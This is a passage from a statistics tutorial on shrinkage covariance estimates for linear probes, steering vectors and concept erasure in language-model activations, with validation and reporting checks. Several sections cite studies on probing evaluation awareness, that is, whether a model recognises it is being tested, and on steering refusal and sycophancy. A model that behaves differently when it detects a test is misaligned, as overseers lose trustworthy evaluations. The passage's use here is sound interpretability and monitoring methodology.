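Singh and colleagues tested each map on GPT-2 large, applying it whenever an activation was closer to the mean of toxic text than to that of non-toxic text. They scored the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt. The average score fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with the means matched and to 0.29 with the covariances matched as well. Perplexity, which is higher for less fluent text, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7, respectively. They also predicted people's professions from Llama-2-7B activations on short biographies and compared the accuracy for men and women. Matching the means barely reduced the gap, from 0.143 to 0.139, while matching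 the covariances too reduced it to 0.085. They had first projected these activations onto 768 principal components, which makes the covariances easier to estimate.

With few prompts, the matrix A can be very wrong. Suppose both classes have the identity as their true covariance, so that A should be the identity, and we estimate each covariance from 200 prompts with d = 4,096 and ρ = 0.1. As in the detector example, each estimate is about 18.6 in the directions its own prompts cover and 0.1 elsewhere. The two sets of directions span random subspaces, which are nearly perpendicular at this size. If they were exactly perpendicular, A would multiply deviations by 0.07 in the directions covered by the original class's prompts and by 13.6 in those covered by the target class's. At ρ = 0.9, the factors are 0.55 and 1.8.

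In directions that neither sample covers, the two errors cancel if ρ and the average variance are the same for both classes. More generally, A is the identity whenever the two estimates are equal. Shrinking both classes more strongly toward the same target, such as their pooled covariance, therefore brings the method closer to just adding δ. A shared target seems a safer default than a separate target for each class.

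### Quadratic steering

If two Gaussian classes have different covariances, the log-odds of the concept are a quadratic function of the activation. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, steer along the gradient of that function,

Σ₁⁻¹(μ₁ − h) − Σ₀⁻¹(μ₀ − h).

The first term moves the activation toward the mean of activations with the concept, and the second moves it away from the mean of those without the concept. Unlike δ, this vector depends on the activation, but only linearly, so one can build the change into the model's weights in advance. The paper reports that quadratic steering matched or improved on a constant vector for truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

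When the covariances are equal, the terms containing h cancel and leave W⁻¹δ. This is the filter, as expected from the gradient of a probe's score. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that the filter is often a weaker steering vector than the pattern.

With fewer examples than dimensions, Zhu and Khalili replace each class covariance by

(1 − ρ)(S_c + S_pool) + ρt_c I,

where S_c is the sample covariance of class c, t_c is its average variance and S_pool is the pooled covariance. Including S_pool limits the false differences between classes. In the example with 200 prompts per class and ρ = 0.1, shrinking each class separately makes the variance in a direction covered by only one class 186 times as large in that class's estimate as in the other. Adding the pooled covariance reduces this ratio to about 3. They also describe an alternative that avoids class covariances by training a quadratic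 probe whose matrix has low rank.

Zhu and Khalili write that ρ = 1 recovers the direction of δ, but this is exactly true only if the classes have the same average variance. Suppose the average variance is 1 with the concept and 1.1 without it, d is 4,096, and δ has length 4. For a typical activation without the concept, the vector at ρ = 1 is the sum of a vector of length 6 toward μ₁ and one of length 3.6 along δ. So even a small difference in average variance can contribute more to the result than δ does. Using one shared t for both classes avoids this.

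### Erasing a concept

Erasure needs only one covariance, V. Let C be the cross-covariance between the activations and the labels, and let Q be a whitening matrix, V^(−½). *LEACE* replaces each activation h by

h − Q⁻¹PQ(h − μ),

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of QC. For a yes-or-no concept, C is pq δ, and the formula becomes

h − δ · δᵀV⁻¹(h − μ)/(δᵀV⁻¹δ).

Erasure thus uses both directions. The filter V⁻¹δ measures how much to remove, and the method subtracts that amount along the pattern δ.

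*LEACE* proves that an affine map hides a concept from every linear classifier exactly when its matrix A satisfies AC = 0. This holds for any invertible Q, even if it whitens nothing. Because P leaves the columns of QC unchanged,

(I − Q⁻¹PQ)C = C − Q⁻¹(QC) = 0.

A poor estimate of V therefore only increases the distortion, which is the mean squared change in the activations, and doesn't weaken the erasure on the data used to compute C. The two-dimensional example shows this increase. In it, a and b are the centred first and second coordinates, and the erasure leaves b unchanged.

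| Covariance used for V | New value of a | Distortion | Covariance with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact (ρ = 0) | 0.80b | 2.8 | 0 |
| shrunk halfway to the identity (ρ = 0.5) | 0.38b | 3.7 | 0 |
| identity (ρ = 1) | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| exact variances, covariance with the wrong sign | −0.80b | 15.6 | 0 |

With the exact covariance, erasure replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second. Full shrinkage gives the ordinary projection perpendicular to δ, which ignores what the second coordinate predicts about the first. Shrinkage can therefore cause more distortion than the exact covariance would, but it protects against a badly wrong covariance estimate.

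For Gaussian activations and a known δ, the earlier rule for probes implies that using S without shrinkage makes the distortion about 1/(1 − d/n) times its minimum. When d = 4,096, the distortion is about 5.5 times the minimum with n = 5,000 vectors, but only about 11% above the minimum with n = 41,000.

When S is singular, the pseudo-inverse still erases the concept on the fitted data if V and C come from the same activations, because the columns of C then lie in the span of the centred activations. If V comes from a small sample of other text, part of C can lie outside the span of that sample's centred activations, and the method leaves that part in place. Any positive intensity ρ fixes this. The concept-erasure library avoids the problem by shrinking V with Bodnar's formula.

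Distortion can also mislead a researcher who uses erasure to find out whether a model relies on a concept. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information (such as whether a word is a noun) from the input to every layer and measured the prediction error in bits per byte. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73. With SAL, an older method that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates, it rose to 3.24. Erasing random directions had no visible effect. Using SAL alone would therefore have made the model seem much more dependent on parts of speech. SAL also omits the constant term, so the lack of adjustment for correlations may not explain the whole difference. Because erasure at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, *LEACE* estimated V and C at each layer after erasing the concept from the layers before it.

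### Replacing one concept with another

MidSteer extends the same formula. Let c₁ be the cross-covariance of the activations with the label of the concept we want to replace, and c₂ the cross-covariance with the label of the new concept. Gaintseva and colleagues look for the smallest affine change that makes the activations covary with the first label as they previously did with the second. For one pair of concepts, their solution simplifies to

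h → h + (c₂ − c₁) · c₁ᵀV⁻¹(h − μ)/(c₁ᵀV⁻¹c₁).

If c₂ is zero, this map is LEACE. Its matrix turns c₁ into c₂ for any invertible V, so errors in V again only increase the distortion. Errors in c₁ make the method replace the wrong thing, and errors in c₂ make it use the wrong replacement.

One of their comparisons shows how much the covariance can matter. They tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, again estimating V from a large general sample. A judge model scored from 0 to 10 how well the steered model still expressed four unrelated concepts, such as mathematics.

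| Method, at the greatest strength | Toxicity score | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| no steering | 0.371 | 8.46 |
| reflection along δ, without V | 0.380 | 3.11 |
| the same reflection with V | 0.346 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 8.48 |

The version without V also doesn't subtract the mean, which may cause part of its damage. MidSteer reduces toxicity further because it has a separate target concept, whereas a reflection only reverses the original one.

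### Erasure on new text

The estimate of V doesn't affect how well a linear classifier can recover the concept on new text, if it is retrained on enough erased activations. LEACE changes an activation only by adding a multiple of the estimated δ. Two versions with different estimates of V therefore differ only along that vector, and an affine map converts either result into the other.

The error in δ matters a great deal, however. Suppose that the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, that their means are a Mahalanobis distance D apart, and that we estimate δ from n₁ and n₀ labelled prompts. Let v = d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), the expected squared Mahalanobis length of the error. After erasure, the squared distance that the best linear classifier can still use is about

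D²v/(D² + v).

The table uses D = 4 and d = 4,096, and it applies whatever the true covariance is.

| Labelled prompts per class | Accuracy of the best linear classifier after erasure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 67% |
| 100,000 | 56% |

Without erasure, this classifier's accuracy would be 98%, so erasure estimated from 100 prompts per class barely reduces it. On those same 200 prompts, the class means are equal after erasure, and a linear classifier appears unable to distinguish the classes. A real adversary would not reach these accuracies, because it also has to learn its direction from limited data. But no choice of ρ lowers the accuracies, and general text improves only the estimate of V, so stronger erasure needs more labelled prompts.

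## Checking an estimate and reporting it

A shrunk covariance matrix always has an inverse, so software returns a direction even when the estimate is poor. The checks below take little compute, and most need only the activations already on disk.

### Whiten prompts that the estimate has not seen

If the estimate is right, whitening with it gives activations from new prompts an identity covariance. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, write the covariance after whitening as Σ̂^(−½) Σ Σ̂^(−½), where Σ is the true covariance and Σ̂ is the shrunk estimate.

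We can check this matrix against the identity by averaging the whitened variance over a group of directions. We can't compare the two entry by entry with 40 held-out prompts, because 40 vectors span at most 40 directions. For Gaussian activations, the average over k directions and m prompts has a standard error of √(2/(mk)), or about 2% for 199 directions and 40 prompts.

It is best to average separately over the directions that the training prompts cover and those they don't. The table shows the expected averages if Σ is the identity, d is 4,096 and the estimate comes from 200 prompts. A value below 1 means the estimate overstates the variance.

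| ρ | 199 covered directions | 3,897 uncovered directions | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 1.11 | 1.07 |

At ρ = 0.9 the overall average looks almost right, although the estimate is three times too large in 199 directions. Checking the estimate on the training prompts would be misleading, because at ρ = 0.1 their whitened variance in the covered directions is about 1.1, close to the value of 1 that a correct estimate would give.

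This check is standard in brain research. *A Reproducible MEG/EEG Group Study With the MNE Software*, a guide to analysing magnetic and electrical brain recordings, says that the average squared whitened signal should be 1 and that 95% of values should lie within ±1.96. It chooses the regularisation by how well a Gaussian predicts left-out data, a method from *Automated model selection in covariance estimation and spatial whitening* (Engemann and Gramfort, 2015). But the 95% rule is a weak test for heavy tails, because a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, also has about 95% of its values in that range. Counting values beyond ±4 is a better test, because they make up 0.36% of that distribution but only 0.006% of a normal one.

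### Compare directions from two halves

Next, we estimate the direction separately from two halves of the prompts and compute the cosine r between the two estimates. If the halves have independent errors of equal size, the cosine between the full-sample mean difference and the true one is about √(2r/(1 + r)). This is 0.96 for r = 0.85 but only 0.43 for r = 0.10.

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) did this for sentiment in four language models. Each language had 25 topics, with four pairs of pleased and annoyed messages per topic. They used ten topics to choose a layer and repeatedly split the other fifteen into halves. At the final token, the cosine between the two halves' mean differences ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 in English but only from 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. In the model where the Yoruba cosine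 was 0.10, a logistic regression still classified 62.5% of new Yoruba messages correctly, with a confidence interval that excluded chance. A probe that classifies better than chance is therefore not evidence that another sample would give the same direction.

The mean difference was more stable than the logistic regression weights in all 23 comparisons. For English in one Gemma model, the cosines were 0.86 and 0.52. But stability is a bad criterion for choosing ρ, because it tends to favour heavy shrinkage whether or not the probe improves. A stable direction can also represent the wrong thing. At one layer, the halves agreed at 0.94, but the direction was almost identical to one for sentence length.

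The two halves of the prompts should also contain different templates. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model recognises a test, by placing the same task texts inside 36 combinations of wording that announced either a test or ordinary use. Two halves of the texts with the same wording gave directions with a cosine of 0.9995, while different wordings gave 0.37. Random halves of a single-template data set will therefore agree almost perfectly even if the direction is specific to the template.

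### Sweep the intensity

We refit the probe at values of ρ from near 0 to 1 and mark the formula's choice on the curve, because the result at that choice alone doesn't show whether the covariance helped. Both ends of the curve are simple methods. With fewer prompts than dimensions, the low end approaches δ⊥, which gives every training prompt one of two scores. At ρ = 1, the identity target gives δ, and the diagonal target gives δ with each coordinate divided by its variance.

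A flat curve means the covariance contributes little, so δ alone would be enough. If the curve is highest at ρ = 1, the estimated correlations are making the results worse, because they are either too noisy or come from unsuitable text. An isolated peak at one value is probably noise. In Bhandari and colleagues' sweep, the validation AUROC fell steadily at high intensities, as we would expect when the correlations are accurate and useful.

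### Shuffle the labels

We then assign the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and ρ. The held-out AUROC should drop to about 0.5. *The Model's Tell* (2026), a study of attacks that extract hidden text, retrained its probes on shuffled labels and obtained 0.50 to 0.52 for system prompts.

One shuffle is not enough with 200 prompts, because the standard error of a chance AUROC is about 0.04 and the highest AUROC among 32 independent layers would average 0.58. Neighbouring layers are correlated, so the actual average would be lower. Bhandari and colleagues used 1,000 shuffles for each test result, which allows p-values as low as 0.001.

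Noël shows that chance alone can produce a high evaluation-awareness score. The published score is the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. He rebuilt the directions after randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference, which removes any information about the concept. These directions still reached 70 to 116% of the published scores. For the smallest model, the published score was 0.211, and the chance level was 0.148 with one prompt format and 0.206 with another.

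He also trained a classifier on the words of the test prompts, without any activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. When word counts separate the classes this well, a high probe score is weak evidence about what the model represents.

Random directions are a weaker control because they involve no fitting and so cannot reveal overfitting. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) draws them from a Gaussian that matches the statistics of the trained probe, which tests whether an arbitrary direction would do as well. For claims about geometry, the equivalent of shuffled labels is a set of random concepts, such as the random word lists of Golechha and colleagues.

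### Estimate the covariance from other text

Re-estimating the covariance from a second corpus will show whether a result depends on the choice of prompts, as one of the two orderings in Godoy Ortiz's study did. One can also compare the two covariances directly by whitening one with the other and looking at the eigenvalues, which are all equal if the matrices differ only in scale. *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) did this for two kinds of input to small image networks. The largest eigenvalue was 2.0 to 3.1 times the smallest. In networks trained with the whitened objective, a score that assumed proportional covariances had an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the optimum, so a mismatch of this size need not matter much. Both samples need many more vectors than dimensions, because otherwise sampling noise alone spreads the eigenvalues.

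In the MNE guide's example of a wrong reference, the covariance comes from an empty-room recording, so ordinary brain activity stands out after whitening as an "interesting" signal. A covariance from encyclopedia text could likewise make every chat prompt look anomalous. The guide also recommends processing the reference recording exactly like the data, which for activations means using the same chat template, layer and token position.

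### Hold out whole prompts or templates

All of these checks fail if related vectors are on both sides of the split. Suppose we keep two tokens from each of four prompts, A to D, and each prompt's two activation vectors lie along its own topic direction. Prompt A gives (1, 0, 0, 0) twice, B gives (0, 1, 0, 0) twice, and so on. We label the prompts by coin flip, and A and B are labeled as having the concept.

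If we train on the first token of each prompt, δ is (½, ½, −½, −½). The second tokens then score ½, ½, −½ and −½, so the accuracy is 100%, although the labels are meaningless. If we hold out A and D entirely, δ is (0, 1, −1, 0). Both held-out prompts then score 0, so the probe doesn't separate them. A whitening check on the second tokens has the same weakness as the accuracy check, because they lie exactly where the first ones did.

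Shuffling the labels reveals this leak only if both tokens of a prompt still share a label afterward. The accuracy then stays at 100% when it should be 50%. If we shuffle the eight tokens' labels separately, the accuracy drops to 50% and the leaky split appears to pass.

Real data sets show the same effect. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses probes to detect false answers to questions about scientists. When the questions were split at random, a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.904 on Llama, close to another method's 0.917. Keeping each scientist's questions on the same side of the split lowered the network's AUROC to 0.765 but the other method's only to 0.908, so the leak had hidden most of the difference between them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) kept variants of the same word together, which lowered a probe's median accuracy from 0.874 to 0.841 and its accuracy on one category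 to chance.

Splitting contrast pairs between the training and test sets can push a probe's accuracy below chance. The two members of a pair are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so a probe that has memorised one misclassifies the other. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), accuracy at one layer was 0.244 when pairs were split and 0.56 when they were kept together. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports 21.75% accuracy for one probe with the same fault. Another probe reached 84.5% because its test set contained exact negatives of its training rows, which its design guaranteed it would classify correctly. The paper's remedy is to split the data by the unit that generates the rows and check that no unit appears in both sets.

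Grouping sometimes changes the score little. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.995 with ordinary folds and 0.996 with all variants of a problem in one fold. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), a probe explained 98.6% of the variance at randomly chosen positions and 97.6% on new sequences, but the random split hid a steady decline in the fit for one process.

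Prompts that are related in any of several ways may need to stay in the same fold. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) keeps each template context in one fold and both members of each pair together.

### Distances without the upward bias

Sampling error makes classes look further apart than they are. If we know the covariance, the estimated squared Mahalanobis distance between two class means averages D² + v, where D² is the true value and v is again d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀). With d = 4,096 and 100 prompts per class, v is 82. Two identical classes then appear to have a squared distance of 82, and classes with a true value of 16 appear to have 98. With 20 prompts per class, v is 410, so concepts with few examples look especially distinct. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns that unequal noise creates this kind of false structure in comparisons of brain activity.

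Neuroscientists remove the bias with the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance. We split the prompts into independent halves, compute a mean difference from each, and use δ_Aᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ δ_B instead of δᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ δ. The errors in the two halves are unrelated, so their product averages zero rather than v.

For the classes with a true value of 16, the estimate from a single split averages 16, with a standard error of 2.8. Diedrichsen and colleagues use several parts, pair each with the average of the others, and divide by the number of dimensions. Using ten parts would reduce the standard error to 2.2. For identical classes, the estimate is negative about half the time, and replacing negative values with zero would bring back the bias.

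The method doesn't correct errors in the covariance. *Representational models* calls the estimate unbiased on the assumption that the error covariance is correct. With a shrunk matrix, we get an unbiased estimate of the distance defined by that matrix, which may differ a lot from D². We should also compute the covariance from deviations around each half's own class means, since otherwise it includes the difference between the halves. The method is specific to distances built from inner products, and *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026) notes that it does not remove the noise bias from correlation distances in the same way.

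Diedrichsen and colleagues shrink toward the diagonal and recommend an intensity of 0.2 to 0.5 for functional MRI, with 0.4 working well. They measured the ten distances between the activity patterns for the fingers of one hand, separately in odd and even runs, and the two sets correlated most strongly in about this range. At 0.4, their formula also accurately predicted the variance of simulated distances.

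ρ can be chosen the same way for activations, but the value 0.4 does not carry over. The simulations had 984 images for 257 voxels (small cubes of brain tissue), almost four images per voxel, while 200 prompts give only one vector for every 20 dimensions. Noise in the simulated voxels was correlated mainly between neighbours, whereas hidden coordinates have no spatial order and can differ greatly in scale. Estimating distances reliably is also a different goal from training an accurate probe.

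### What to report

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Layer and token position | scale and outliers differ between them |
| Numbers of prompts, templates and vectors | related vectors contain less information than independent ones |
| Type of covariance and source text | total, within-class and uncentred matrices differ |
| Target, and any standardising | the same ρ gives another direction with another target |
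| Intensity, and how it was chosen | the squared-error formula and a labelled search can disagree widely |
| Participation ratio | it largely determines the formula's ρ |
| Unit held out in each fold | leaks can raise or lower the score |
| Results near ρ = 0, at the chosen ρ and at ρ = 1 | they show what the covariance contributed |
| Split-half cosine and shuffled-label result | they show stability and the true chance level |

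*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) is a good example of how to report several of these items. It specifies 600 hidden states from two named prompt sets, the last non-padding token, a separate covariance for each layer and a ridge of 0.001. To convert the ridge to a shrinkage intensity, a reader also needs the average variance at each layer.

An estimated participation ratio means little without the sample size. In a simulation by Godoy Ortiz with 16 vectors, the estimate was 10.7 when the true ratio was 40. The earlier correction, 1/PR ≈ 1/R + 1/n, predicts 10.9 with n = 15 degrees of freedom.

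Small processing choices also belong in the report. Noël wrote twelve versions of one published method, all consistent with its description. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, roughly ten times as much as the choice of model. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* describes a probe on Mistral-7B that performed at chance when the software inserted the start-of-text marker twice. Removing the duplicate changed both the selected layer and the score.

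### An illustration with 200 prompts

The data in this example are hypothetical, and the results are what random matrix theory predicts for them. Half of the 200 prompts contain the concept, and each prompt has its own template. The activations are Gaussian with d = 4,096. Within each class, the variance is 50 in 20 directions, 1.5 in 300 directions and 0.05 in the other 3,776. The squared length of δ is 112, of which 100 lies in the first group and 12 in the second. The researcher knows none of this and proceeds as follows:

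1. Record the last-token activation of each prompt at layer 16 and subtract the class means, which leaves 198 degrees of freedom.
2. Look for dominant directions. The largest has about 5% of the variance, so it needs no separate treatment.
3. Compute the participation ratio from the 200 × 200 matrix of inner products. It is 42, which gives ρ = 0.21 with the scaled identity as target.
4. Estimate δ and solve the 200 × 200 system for the LDA direction.

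To check the estimate, the researcher runs five-fold cross-validation and refits everything on 160 prompts each time, which raises the formula's ρ to 0.25. The whitened variance of the held-out prompts is about 0.5 in the covered directions and 1.4 in the others. A Mahalanobis detector would need its threshold set on held-out prompts, but a probe may still work well.

The next table gives the held-out AUROC. For the last column, the researcher estimates the covariance from 5,000 further prompts in the same format but without the concept, and δ from the labelled prompts as before.

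| ρ | Covariance from 160 prompts | Covariance from 5,000 other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| formula's choice (0.25 and 0.01) | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1 (δ alone) | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With the small sample, using the covariance clearly helps, but the exact shrinkage intensity ρ doesn't matter. Although the larger sample gives a far better covariance estimate, the probe is far worse at the formula's ρ. The inverse of the covariance estimate gives great weight to the 3,776 low-variance directions, where the estimated δ is pure error. The formula doesn't account for errors in δ, and only the sweep shows that ρ should be much higher.

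With shuffled labels, the AUROC averages 0.50. The LDA directions from two halves of the 200 prompts have a cosine of only 0.20, compared with 0.63 for the mean differences, even though LDA makes the better probe. If the further prompts were not available, the report could read:

> We collected one last-token activation vector at layer 16 from each of 200 prompts, each from a different template. We shrank the within-class covariance toward a scaled identity, using ρ = 0.21 from the formula. The participation ratio was 42. In five-fold cross-validation with whole templates held out, the AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.91 near ρ = 0 and 0.84 at ρ = 1. With shuffled labels, the AUROC was 0.50. The split-half cosine was 0.20.

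These results support using the direction to detect the concept in similar prompts, but the low split-half cosine is a reason not to interpret the direction's coordinates or compare it with other concept directions.
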